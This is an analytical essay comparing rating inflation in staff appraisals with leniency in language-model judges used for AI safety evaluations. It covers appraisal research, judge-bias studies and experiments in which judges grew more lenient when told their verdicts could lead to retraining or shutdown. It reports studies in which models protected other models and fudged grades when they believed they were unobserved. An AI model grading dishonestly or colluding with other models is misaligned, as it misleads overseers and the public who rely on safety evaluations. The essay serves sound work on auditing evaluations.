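# Rating inflation in automated safety evaluation: what research on staff appraisal predicts for language-model judges

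## Staff appraisals, model judges and the causes of inflated ratings

Performance appraisal is the formal rating of an employee's work, usually once or twice a year. The rater is usually a supervisor, and the employee being rated is called the ratee. Employers use the results to set pay, decide whom to promote or dismiss, and tell staff how they are doing. Many raters give marks higher than the work deserves, a habit that researchers call leniency or rating inflation. Complaints about "high markers" go back at least to 1922 (McNeal, 2019, *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*).

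Safety testing of artificial intelligence now uses a similar arrangement. Before releasing a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), a company tests how often the model does something dangerous. The tests produce far more text than people can read, so a second language model, the model judge, reads the output and marks each item safe or unsafe against written criteria. Often the company that built the rated model also picks the judge, writes the criteria and decides what score is good enough. Appraisal researchers have spent decades studying what happens to ratings when someone involved wants them to be high, so their work is a reasonable place to look for predictions about model judges.

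### Inflation, compression and real improvement

The measuring instrument in an appraisal is both the form and the person who fills it in. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of appraisal research, treats the two as inseparable, because a rating scale measures nothing until somebody uses it. Likewise, written criteria measure nothing until a model judge applies them, and two models may apply the same criteria differently.

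Inflation and compression are different faults in ratings. Inflated ratings are higher on average than the performance deserves. Compressed ratings bunch together, so that good and bad work look more alike than they are. Suppose three employees deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3 on a five-point scale. A supervisor who gives them 3, 4 and 5 has inflated the ratings without compressing them. One who gives 2, 2 and 2 has compressed them without inflating them, and one who gives 4, 4 and 5 has done both.

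Which fault does more harm depends on what the ratings are for. An employer who wants to promote the best of the three can still do so from 3, 4 and 5. But if everyone with a 3 or more keeps their job, the same ratings let the weakest employee through. A safety evaluation with a fixed pass mark works like the second case, so even a perfectly uniform inflation can change the decision. (Order is not safe either once several raters are involved. If one supervisor is more lenient than another, their staff end up in the wrong order relative to each other.)

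In practice, staff ratings look both high and bunched together. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) reports that employers using five-point scales put 60 to 70% of staff in the top two categories. It also describes the drug company Merck, which in the 1980s used a thirteen-category scale and placed the vast majority of its employees in the top five categories.

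Still, a high average does not by itself show inflation. McNeal reviews the ways researchers have tried to detect it, and the two easiest are unreliable. One compares the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the staff are average overall. That is doubtful, since many employers spend money on hiring and training to get better staff. The other treats a cluster of ratings near the top of the scale as a sign of leniency. But a good manager's team may deserve high ratings, since managers affect how well their people work. An average that rises from year to year is also ambiguous, because the staff may have improved or the raters may have become more lenient.

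A comparison with the ratee's true performance settles the matter. McNeal calls this the gold standard, but adds that nobody can know true performance exactly, so researchers estimate it. Sometimes they can count something, as Farh and Werbel did in 1986 when they compared students' ratings of their own class participation with how often the students had actually taken part. Sometimes a panel of experts watches the same work under good conditions, and researchers use the panel's average rating as the estimate. Field researchers have more often averaged the ratings of several colleagues. This takes little effort, but if all the colleagues are lenient, their average will be too, and the comparison won't reveal the inflation.

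McNeal points out that an employer hardly needs a supervisor's opinion where a good objective measure exists. Ratings therefore matter most in the jobs where they are hardest to check. The National Research Council reports that a search of more than fifty years of published work found only 23 studies, covering 3,178 workers in total, that compared ratings with measures such as output. A later meta-analysis, which McNeal cites, found a correlation of 0.39 between ratings and objective measures, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together in exact proportion.

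We can learn little about inflation from that correlation, because it would be the same if every supervisor added one point to every rating. Ratings could track output perfectly and still all be too high. Appraisals can also be useful when the correlation is modest. In *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?*, Cappelli and Conyon (2016) analysed the records of one US firm from 2001 to 2007 and found that scores were informative and varied considerably, both between employees and for the same employee over time.

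### What managers say about their own ratings

Statistics of this kind cannot show whether a supervisor misjudged the work or judged it correctly and wrote down a different rating. In a study published in 1987, Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia interviewed 60 executives about how they rated their subordinates. Later writers on deliberate distortion repeatedly cite the study. Jantz (2003) describes its method in *An Analysis of the Political Considerations That Influence the Performance Appraisal Process*. The interviews were semi-structured, with set topics and open answers. The executives came from large organisations and averaged more than 20 years of work and 13 years of management. The researchers counted something as a finding only if at least 72% of the interviewees had brought it up.

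The executives said they cared more about using ratings to reward and motivate people than about accuracy. They generally thought there were good reasons for altering a rating, and they regarded doing so as within their discretion. *Politics and directors' performance evaluation* (Cowley, 2005) quotes one executive who cared less about describing an employee accurately than about "generating ratings that keep things cooking".

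Their reasons for inflating, as Jantz and Cowley report them, were practical:

- A higher rating improved a subordinate's chance of a raise or a promotion.
- It protected someone whose work had slipped because of personal problems.
- It kept knowledge of a problem inside the department, and kept a bad verdict out of a written record that the employee and others might later read.
- It spared the working relationship, since a low rating could damage trust.
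- It could remove somebody, through a promotion "up and out" of the department.

The wider literature adds two more motives for inflating ratings. Jantz notes that supervisors do it to avoid an argument with the person they are rating. McNeal observes that staff ratings can affect how the organisation judges their supervisor, so high ratings may make the supervisor look like a better manager. *Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* sorts such motives into those that serve the employee and those that serve the rater. In practice one rating can serve both, as when it earns a subordinate a raise and makes them more cooperative.

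The executives also rated people too low, though less often, to shock someone into working harder, to punish a difficult employee or to build a written case for dismissal. They thought politics mattered more near the top of the hierarchy and where senior managers practised it themselves, and less where executives expected their own superiors to scrutinise what they had written.

Sixty people's accounts of their own conduct can establish that deliberate inflation happens and what it is for, but not how much of the total inflation it explains. In Navy interviews from the same year, summarised by the National Research Council, most raters likewise said that they thought about what a high or low rating would lead to before they filled in the form, and then filled it in to get the outcome they wanted. Cowley, however, interviewed eight directors and eight of the senior officers who supervise such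 directors, all in university student affairs, and neither group thought that politics significantly influenced their evaluations. Better data will be hard to get, because most organisations officially treat distortion as an offence and few want to help a researcher measure it.

Inflation can also occur without any such calculation. Golman and Bhatia show mathematically that a manager who wants to be accurate can still give ratings that are too high if she is unsure how good the work was and minds underrating people more than overrating them.

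All these raters have colleagues, budgets and careers. A model judge does not, but the people who set it up do, so it helps to know where in an automated evaluation people make choices.

### An automated safety evaluation, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer wants to know how often its new chatbot will help a user write a phishing email, a message that tricks the recipient into giving away a password.

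1. The developer assembles 1,000 test prompts that ask for such emails, some openly and some in disguise (as material for a security course, say). It can write them itself or take them from a public collection.
2. The chatbot answers each prompt. The developer decides what standing instructions the chatbot works under and how many tries each prompt gets. Here it is one.
3. A program copies each prompt and answer into a longer text, the judge prompt, which also contains the grading criteria. The developer has written these. They tell the judge to mark an answer unsafe if it contains a message that someone could send with little editing.
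4. The judge, a language model that the developer has selected, returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.
5. The program adds up the verdicts. The judge has marked 12 answers unsafe, so the failure rate is 1.2%.
6. The developer compares this with its pass mark, a failure rate of 2%.
7. The chatbot passes, and the developer releases it.

In this example the developer trained the model that wrote the answers and chose everything except the wording of the answers and the verdicts. Other evaluations give the developer less control. An outside tester may supply the prompts or the judge, and public test sets such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardise important parts of the procedure (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). But *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of 373 studies, found no single broad protocol that evaluators apply consistently across the leading models. Organisations use different judges and attacks,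 allow different numbers of attempts and report results differently.

Two evaluations can correctly report very different failure rates for the same chatbot just because they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose that each disguised request has a 1% chance of getting past the chatbot on each try, and that the tries are independent. An evaluation with one try per request will report a failure rate of about 1%. If it allows a hundred tries and counts a request as failed when any of them succeeds, it will report about 63%.

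Developers commonly publish such results in a system card, a document that describes a model and the tests it went through. Ulurmak and Kurban sensibly suggest that a system card may be a good source on the procedure the developer says it followed without being independent evidence of how the model's safety compares with that of other models.

Step 4 corresponds to the supervisor's rating, and it raises the same problem of an independent measure. The quantity to know is the judge's detection rate, the share of truly unsafe outputs that it marks unsafe. If the judge never flags a safe answer by mistake, then

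reported failure rate = true failure rate × detection rate.

If the judge caught only half of the unsafe answers, the true failure rate behind the reported 1.2% would be 2.4%, and a chatbot that should have failed would pass. If the next version scores 0.6%, it may have become safer. But the same score would result if it failed as often as before and the judge's detection rate had dropped from 50% to 25%, perhaps because the new version words its harmful answers more carefully.

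False alarms can also make a poor judge look accurate. If the true failure rate is 2.4%, a judge that misses half of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1.2% of the safe ones will report a failure rate of almost exactly 2.4%, even though about half of the answers it flags are safe.

The solution is to have careful people label a sample of the answers and compare their labels with the judge's. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that evaluation by language models can add uncertainty when nobody anchors it to human judgement or to the task itself. People who evaluate AI have an advantage over appraisal researchers here, because they can keep the answers for anyone with access to reread, whereas most of an employee's past work can't be observed again.

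The choice of judge probably deserves as much attention as the choice of supervisor. McNeal cites an analysis of ratings of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses in which more than a quarter of the variation came from how lenient or severe the rater was. Language models may not differ from one another to the same degree, but a developer that can try several judges before choosing one could benefit from whatever differences there are.

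### Who holds which role

In a company, the supervisor rates her staff, and their ratings also reflect on her. But the employer that designs the form has a mostly undivided interest in accuracy, because it pays for inflated ratings through unearned raises and promotions.

When a developer evaluates its own model, it both designs the form and gains from a high score. It also has some reason to want accuracy, because an unsafe product can hurt the company. But much of the harm from a wrong "safe" verdict falls on the public, which chose none of the seven steps. The judge may also rate its own output, or that of a related model, too highly, a tendency known as self-preference.

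| Role | Staff appraisal | Developer's own safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the rating | Employee | Rated model |
| Gives the rating | Supervisor | Model judge |
| Sets the criteria and the pass mark | Employer | Developer |
| Acts on the result | Employer | Developer |
| Gains from a high rating | Employee, often the supervisor too | Developer |
| Bears the cost of an inflated rating | Mainly the employer | Mainly the public, sometimes the developer |
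| Holds two roles that conflict | Supervisor: gives the ratings and looks better when they are high | Developer: sets the test and gains from a high score. Judge, in some evaluations: rates itself or a related model |

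## How an honest judgement becomes an inflated rating

A supervisor rating an employee first forms a private opinion of how good the work was, then decides what to write on the form. Her opinion may be wrong because she saw only part of the work or mistook a confident manner for competence. Her motives can then lead her to write a rating that differs from her opinion. The executives whom Longenecker and his colleagues interviewed were describing this second step. They could speak of altering a rating only because they thought they knew what the unaltered one would have been.

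An inflated rating looks the same on the form whether the supervisor misjudged the work or judged it correctly and reported a higher rating, but better information will help only in the first case. Economists have built formal models that separate judgement from reporting, and one of these models has been tested in a fairly thorough experiment.

### A model with a motive in it

*Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2022) adapts a model that the economists Prendergast and Topel published in 1996. In the model, a supervisor knows how workers typically perform and has seen a sample of one worker's output. She wants her rating to be accurate, and she also cares to some degree how the worker fares.

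Her private opinion comes first. A sample contains luck as well as skill, so a sensible supervisor does not take it at face value. She mixes it with what she knows about workers in general:

best estimate = w × observed performance + (1 − w) × typical performance

The weight w equals nV / (nV + N), where V is the variance of true performance among workers, N is the variance of the luck in one observation, and n is the number of observations. The more observations she has, the closer w gets to 1 and the less her judgement depends on how the typical worker performs.

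Then she chooses a rating r. What she gets out of it is

care × worth × r − ½ × accuracy weight × expected (r − true performance)²

Here "care" is her concern for the worker, and "worth" is what each extra point brings the worker, in money or in pleasure. The accuracy weight combines her own wish to be right with any reward for being right. The expected squared error consists of an uncertainty she can do nothing about, plus (r − best estimate)². Raising r slightly therefore gains her care × worth, and costs her accuracy weight × (r − best estimate). At the best estimate itself that cost is zero, so a supervisor who cares at all will inflate at least a little. She stops where gain and cost are equal:

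reported rating = best estimate + (care × worth) / accuracy weight

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, typical performance is 6, and the supervisor has watched one worker once, performing at a level of 3. If the two variances are equal, w is one half and her best estimate is 4.5. If the inflation term is 1, she reports 5.5, and the worker clears a pass mark of 5. If accuracy were four times as important to her, her best estimate would still be 4.5, but the inflation term would shrink to 0.25, so she would report 4.75 and the worker would fail.

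The example of a second worker shows that inflation and compression have separate causes. She has seen him perform once, at a level of 9. Her best estimate for him is 7.5, and she reports 8.5. Her observations of the two workers were six points apart, but her ratings are three points apart. The gap narrowed while she was forming her estimates, and adding one point to both didn't change it. Without a motive to inflate, she would have reported 4.5 and 7.5, which are compressed but not inflated. With the same motive but no doubt about what she had seen, she would have reported 4 and 10, which are inflated but still six points apart.

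Compression can also lift a weak worker above a pass mark. A worker whose true level is 3 will receive 4.5 on average from an honest supervisor who has seen one sample. If the pass mark is 4, the worker will usually pass.

### The experiment

In November 2019 Kusterer and Sliwka recruited 780 people on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them type out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker saw ten pages of ten images, with 17 to 25 seconds per page. On average, workers got 42.5 of the 100 images right. Other people acted as supervisors, and each rated one worker from 0 to 100%. The rating was supposed to reflect the share of images typed correctly. Each supervisor saw how all the workers had scored, plus her own worker's results on either one or four pages drawn at random.

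In some treatments the worker earned two cents for every percentage point of the rating. The experimenters, not the supervisor, paid this bonus. In some treatments they also paid the supervisor for accuracy. She started with $4 and lost more of it the further her rating was from the truth. When both payments applied, a supervisor who added ten points to an otherwise exact rating gave the worker an extra 20 cents and lost 4 cents herself. Each of the six treatments had 130 pairs.

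| Bonus for worker | Pay for accuracy | Pages seen | Average performance | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 42.7 | 50.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |

When nobody's pay depended on the rating, supervisors were right on average. Knowing that someone's bonus depended on it was enough to raise ratings by 8.3 points, or about a fifth. These supervisors were rating strangers they would never meet, so most of the reasons Longenecker's executives gave for inflating ratings, such as protecting a working relationship or the department's name, did not apply.

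Paying raters for accuracy removed about two thirds of the leniency that the bonus had caused. Without the bonus, paying for accuracy didn't change average ratings, because there was no leniency to remove. Few employers can copy this remedy exactly, since they don't know the true score.

The bonus raised the ratings of weak and strong workers by similar amounts, as the formula implies. Other motives may affect ratings less evenly. In research summarised by HKUST, a Hong Kong university, Xiaoye May Wang, Kin Fai Ellick Wong and Jessica Kwong asked students to rate members of their own project groups. Students who wanted to keep the peace raised the scores of low and medium performers a good deal and those of high performers hardly at all. When students rated contestants on the television programme *The Apprentice*, whom they did not have to work with, the same goal had no significant effect,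 but a goal of motivating people still raised the scores of low performers. So a motive can compress ratings as well as inflate them. This makes a pass mark less reliable, because the extra points go to the people most likely to be below it.

Seeing four pages instead of one made supervisors follow the evidence more closely. A ten-point difference in observed performance moved the rating by about seven points, up from five. Even so, the ratings did not spread out, and if anything they varied less, because better-informed supervisors also made fewer random mistakes. In every treatment, ratings varied more than true performance did. An employer who checks for compression by looking at the spread of ratings could easily be misled.

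Kusterer and Sliwka's results did not fit the prediction that, if sympathy drives inflation, sympathetic supervisors should inflate more, especially when the worker's money is at stake. They measured sympathy by having each supervisor divide small sums between herself and a randomly chosen worker, and classed 55% of supervisors as prosocial. With no bonus and no pay for accuracy, prosocial supervisors rated 8.7 points higher than the others on the same evidence. With the bonus, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could easily be chance. Prosocial supervisors also spent longer on the rating (110 seconds, compared with 86), followed the evidence more closely and tended to make smaller errors.

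Kusterer and Sliwka suggest that people who care about others take rating them more seriously. In the formula's terms, kindness seems to increase both the weight on accuracy and the care for the ratee. It also makes people read the evidence better, an effect the formula doesn't include. An employer probably couldn't fix inflation by appointing less caring supervisors.

### Inflation from doubt

In Golman and Bhatia's model, the supervisor gains nothing from a high rating itself, but she minds rating a worker too low λ times as much as rating him too high by the same amount. If she raises a rating slightly, her dissatisfaction falls by λ per point if the worker is better than the rating and rises by 1 per point if he is worse. She therefore keeps raising the rating until the probability that he is worse than it reaches λ / (1 + λ). When λ = 1, that probability is one half, and she reports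 her best estimate. When λ = 3, it is three quarters, and she reports a rating she thinks is probably too high.

This can produce the same rating as the bonus did. If true performance and luck each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the supervisor's best estimate for the worker seen once at 3 is still 4.5, give or take about 1.4. With λ = 3 she reports roughly 5.5, and he again passes.

The two models predict different ratings once the supervisor has more information. After four observations that average 3, her best estimate falls to 3.6 in both models. In Kusterer and Sliwka's model, she still adds a full point and reports 4.6. In Golman and Bhatia's model, she now adds only 0.6 and reports 4.2, and she would add nothing if she knew the truth.

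The experiment gives Golman and Bhatia little support on this point. Supervisors who saw four pages rated about 1.2 points lower than those who saw one, a difference that could easily be due to chance and is small next to the effect of the bonus. The estimate is imprecise, so the true reduction could still be three or four points. Golman and Bhatia also cite a field study by Bol (2011), which found more bias where information was harder to gather and managers were close to their staff, so doubt may matter more in an office than on MTurk.

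### Whose motive is it when the rater is a language model?

Forming an opinion has an obvious counterpart in a model judge, which can misread an answer or know too little chemistry to see that the answer is dangerous. It is harder to say what corresponds to the motive term.

The judge might be pursuing a goal, such as keeping the rated model in service. If so, it should be lenient when a low score would harm that model, harsh when a high score would harm it, and neutral when the score has no consequences. It should also be most lenient just below the pass mark, since raising a score from 3 to 4 achieves nothing when the pass mark is 5. Models can behave this way in staged tests. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 acted to protect another model although nobody had given them that goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly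 scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some of them pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and fudged the scores when they thought nobody was.

Training might instead have given the judge a habit of softening its verdicts in certain settings. A habit responds to the wording of the model's input, whatever the consequences, so it should persist even where leniency defeats any purpose we could attribute to the judge. It could also take the form Golman and Bhatia describe. A judge that has learned to treat a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss will call an output unsafe only when it is more than 75% sure, and will rate every more doubtful case safe.

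*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) favours a trained disposition as the explanation for why judges became more lenient after reading what their verdicts would lead to. Its main reason is that judges were lenient even when high scores would release the rated model to millions of users, which ought to make a judge careful. But that holds only if the judge is concerned about the public, since a judge trying to help the rated model would be lenient there too. A better test would tell the judge that high-scoring models will be shut down, because a judge trying to help the model would then score it lower, while a trained disposition would still produce lenient scores.

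Ratings can also be inflated when the judge has no motive to inflate them. A developer may try several judges and keep the one that gives its product the best results. The motive is then the developer's, and the inflation comes from choosing a judge that was already lenient. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes strong pressure on developers to choose favourable tasks and prompting methods. A developer can produce the same effect without intending to deceive anyone, for example by dropping a judge because it "flags too much".

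If selection inflates the ratings, the judge in use should be more lenient than the typical candidate, regardless of the consequences described in the prompt. The gap should grow with the number of candidates and with how much they differ. It should persist on new outputs if the judges really differ in leniency, but fade if the developer chose one whose high ratings were due to chance.

### How far judges stray without any motive

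Language-model judges differ in leniency much more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model marked 30 points above the human graders and the harshest 189 points below. On sets of English essays, the average marks of two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the models differed by 15 to 33%. Yet all twelve models correlated about equally well with the human marks on the Portuguese essays (between 0.47 and 0.56), so choosing a judge by that correlation would not reveal how lenient it is. Leniency can also change when a model is updated, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

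Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than people, which a theory of universal leniency would not predict. Some judges also compressed the range of scores. On the Portuguese essays, the judges overrated the weakest fifth and underrated the strongest fifth, though Sunkavalli warns that random errors in the human marks would create part of that pattern. A check that avoids this problem found clear compression on two of four sets of English essays, none on the third, and the reverse on the fourth.

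On other tasks, judges are lenient. *OSReward* (2026) reports that judges deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer made three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. The judges relied on the agent's own account far more than on the screenshots, so they accepted failed runs that ended with a claim of success. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), where most of the criteria described faults, four of five judges were more lenient than human experts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges often rated documents as more relevant to a search than people did, and rarely as less relevant. Sometimes a single judge stands out, as in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), where Gemma-4-31B gave higher average marks than four other judges on all five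 criteria.

A safety judge's job is also to find faults, so its errors seem more likely to resemble those of *OSReward* than those of the essay graders. This is a guess based on similar tasks, and a developer could check it for a particular judge with a few hundred human labels.

Irrelevant details also change verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better, then asked again after a change that should usually make no difference, such as swapping the answers, inventing a citation or rewriting one answer in an emotional tone. They subtracted the changes that occur when a judge receives the same question twice. Five judges from 2026 still reacted wrongly to between 8.6 and 11.3 prompts in 100, averaged over the tests. Answer order, long the best-known weakness, affected at most 6 in 100 for these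 judges, compared with 21 and 37 for two judges from 2024. Reactions to tone and citations had not weakened.

Comparing two answers cannot reveal whether a judge is lenient, because favouring one answer means disfavouring the other. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven somewhat older language-model judges score single answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, when they raised it at all. A developer would apparently raise its model's scores more by removing unfavourable cues from the output than by adding praise.

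To show that a judge has a motive, an experimenter has to give the same judge the same outputs with and without the supposed motive, and the change has to exceed what an irrelevant sentence would cause. A lenient average isn't enough, because the judge may have been lenient on that task from the start. The comparison with an irrelevant sentence is needed because adding any text may change verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues gave eight judges of a special type notes about the supposed identity of an answer's author. Notes naming groups that face discrimination changed no more verdicts than a note reading "software engineer", so any added note would have had about the same effect.

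### Printed verdicts and what lies behind them

Researchers can ask a supervisor what she privately thinks, and with a language model they can look at the probabilities behind the verdict. Before it prints a word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so researchers can add up the probabilities of the words that mean "yes" and compare the total with that for the words that mean "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that the printed verdict omits most of this information. A judge can print "safe" whether it gave that verdict a probability of 95% or 55%.

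Pressure on a judge can have an effect that its verdicts don't show. The judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested are typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. For four kinds of irrelevant cue, the typical model's probability shifted by over 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. Verdicts flipped about as often. Most flips were close calls. In all but two of the tests, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

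But the probability is no more accurate than the verdict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that judges were about as confident when they wrongly called a document relevant as when they correctly did so, and sometimes more confident.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined the internal activity of 50 judges, using pairs of answers in which the one that looks better on the surface is worse. The judges' printed verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the judge's internal activity as input, on some of the human labels, and it agreed with people 84.6% of the time. Shorter answers tend to win in this collection, so the probe could have relied on length alone. With length and other surface features removed, it still agreed 68.6% of the time, compared with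 50.7% for a probe trained on scrambled labels.

These judges contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that this information can be read from a judge's internal activity and that editing this activity changes the verdict. They do not show that the judge used the information to form an opinion, so the judge may not be comparable to a supervisor who writes a rating she knows is wrong. The internal information also lost its advantage over the verdict when judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria, which is how safety judges usually work. That result is far from final, since it rests on two collections with 80 human scores each, but it suggests that a safety judge's internal activity may hold no better verdict than the one it gives.

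Xu and colleagues identified the direction in which an unfavourable cue shifts a judge's internal activity. Adding that shift to an answer without the cue lowered its score, and subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had much less effect. This shows that the cue acts inside the model before any score appears, but not whether it lowers the judge's assessment of the answer or only the score the judge gives.

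The same method could settle whether a motive changes the judge's judgement or only its report. A researcher would train a probe to recognise unsafe outputs while the judge works under neutral instructions, and then give the judge a reason to be lenient. If the probe still indicates "unsafe" when the judge prints "safe", the motive has changed only the report; if both change, it has changed the judgement. Neither Mukherjee and Sitaram nor Xu and colleagues gave their judges such a reason, though both teams had the tools for this test. Gupta and colleagues did give one, but they only compared printed verdicts and searched one judge's written reasoning, which never mentioned the consequences.

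## When the rating has consequences for the one being rated

In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that supervisors would give higher ratings when pay or promotion depended on them than when the ratings were used only for research. Researchers call this difference the purpose effect. The MTurk experiment, in which a bonus for the worker raised ratings, is a recent example. About half of the earlier studies found no such effect.

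### The purpose effect in staff appraisal

Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. Each experiment set the purpose of the rating, so that some raters thought a decision depended on it and others thought it was for research or staff development. On average, ratings for decisions were 0.32 standard deviations higher.

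The raw difference was 0.25 standard deviations. Random error widens the spread of ratings, which makes a difference measured in standard deviations look smaller. To correct for this, Jawahar and Williams divided the raw figure by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which they took to be 0.60 from earlier research. For an employer with a pass mark, the raw figure is still the relevant one, because real ratings contain the error. If 10% of staff would fall below the pass mark on research ratings, and ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.25 standard deviations leaves only about 6% below it.

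Three studies supplied 92% of the total sample of 57,775, and one of them, by Pritchard, Peters and Harris, supplied 34,504. Meta-analyses usually give large studies more weight, which here produces a raw average of 0.40, or 0.31 without the Pritchard study. Jawahar and Williams instead counted all 22 studies equally and got a raw average of 0.25, or 0.24 without that study.

They also had to drop studies that didn't report enough numbers to calculate an effect. At least one of these had found no purpose effect, so the average may be a little too high. Missing studies are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it would take 528 unpublished studies with no effect to bring the raw average down to 0.01.

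The average effect is fairly well established, but it is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The 95% confidence interval for the raw average runs from 0.12 to 0.38. The credibility interval, which estimates how much the true effect varies between settings, runs from −0.46 to 1.11. If the true effects follow a bell curve, then in roughly one setting in five, ratings would be *lower* when they have consequences. Chance explains only 2% of the variation between the studies, so Jawahar and Williams looked for differences in how researchers had run them.

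| What differed | Larger effect | Smaller effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Field: 0.41 | Laboratory: 0.09 | Yes |
| Raters | People in organisations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 | Yes |
| Direction | Rating a subordinate: 0.40 | Rating a superior: 0.09 | Yes |
| What the rater saw | Live work: 0.41 | Written description: 0.15; video: −0.04 | Only live against video |
| Form | Ordinary rating scale: 0.34 | Forced choice: 0.18; scale with described behaviours: 0.03 | No |
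| What the rater produced | Ratings: 0.34 | Direct decisions about staff: 0.32 | No |

The first three differences are significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The comparisons probably also overlap, because managers in field studies often rate subordinates whom they have watched at work. So we can't tell from the table which of these features matters most. We also can't conclude that the form makes no difference, because only three of the studies used forced-choice forms, which were designed specifically to stop raters from inflating, and only two used scales with described behaviours.

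It is still fairly clear that the effect is large when a manager rates a real subordinate and the result counts, and small when a student rates a stranger in a laboratory. Jawahar and Williams point out that laboratory ratings have little or no consequence for anyone, whereas a manager has to keep working with the person she rated.

It is less clear whether ratings made for decisions also become less informative. In research that Jawahar and Williams cite, job interview scores correlated at 0.47 with later performance ratings collected for research, and only 0.36 with those made for decisions. For two ability tests, however, the correlation was higher with ratings made for decisions (0.83 versus 0.57), although the 0.83 figure came from only 581 people.

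A model judge that is told about consequences is in some ways more like the student than the manager, because it will not have to work with the rated model or defend the score to it. This comparison suggests that a stakes statement (a sentence telling the judge what its verdicts will lead to) should have only a small effect. But the students presumably knew that nothing would happen to anyone, while a judge may be unable to tell a staged consequence from a real one.

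### Telling a judge what its verdicts will do

Gupta and colleagues gave three judges the same 1,520 answers with and without a stakes statement. The prompts came from three public collections: HarmBench and WildGuard, which contain prompts meant to draw out harmful help, and MT-Bench, which contains ordinary questions. Each prompt had a harmless answer, a refusal, an overtly harmful answer and an ambiguous one. In the paper's example, the ambiguous answer correctly explains which household chemicals react together but leaves out the safety advice.

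The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. All three are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. Each judged every answer under four different system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before its task), for a planned total of 18,240 verdicts:

- The neutral prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant.
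- The retraining prompt added that models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining.
- The shutdown prompt added that such models would be permanently removed from service.
- The deployment prompt added that models with consistently high scores would go out to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues report that the share of answers marked unsafe fell by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points on average, depending on the statement. The share fell most for ambiguous answers. The largest drop they highlight was on the ambiguous HarmBench answers, where DeepSeek-R1 marked 23.3% unsafe instead of 33.1%, a difference of about 15 answers out of 150. The abstract mentions this drop in connection with retraining and shutdown, but it occurred under the deployment prompt. The shutdown prompt lowered the same figure by only 2.3 points.

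A drop of that size could change the result of an evaluation. The developer with the phishing tests, for example, has a pass mark of a 2% failure rate. Suppose 7% of its chatbot's answers are harmful, all of the ambiguous kind, and the judge never flags a harmless answer. If the judge catches 33.1% of the harmful answers, it will report a failure rate of 2.3%, and the chatbot will fail. If it catches only 23.3%, it will report 1.6%, and the chatbot will pass with the same answers. Any chatbot that would otherwise have scored between 2.0% and 2.8% would pass because of the stakes statement.

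The typical drop was much smaller. Across the three judges, three statements and two safety collections, the share of ambiguous answers marked unsafe fell from 38.3% to 34.7%. A drop of that size would help only a chatbot that would otherwise score between 2.0% and 2.2%. For overtly harmful answers, the share fell from 81.5% to 80.0%, which would hardly ever change a result. A stakes statement therefore matters mainly for systems close to the pass mark whose failures are debatable.

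### Recounting the results

The reported averages of about 3 points don't match the results in the paper's appendix. Gupta and colleagues describe them as averages over HarmBench and WildGuard, but the appendix rows for those two collections average to a drop of 1.6 points. Of the nine averages the paper gives for particular judges and statements, five match HarmBench alone, where the effect was much stronger than on WildGuard.

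| Type of answer | HarmBench: marked unsafe under neutral prompt | HarmBench: average change (points) | WildGuard: marked unsafe under neutral prompt | WildGuard: average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 11.1% | −2.0 | 3.1% | +0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 36.8% | −5.9 | 39.8% | −1.3 |
| Overtly harmful | 85.4% | −2.2 | 77.6% | −0.8 |
| Refusal | 0.7% | −0.6 | 1.1% | 0.0 |

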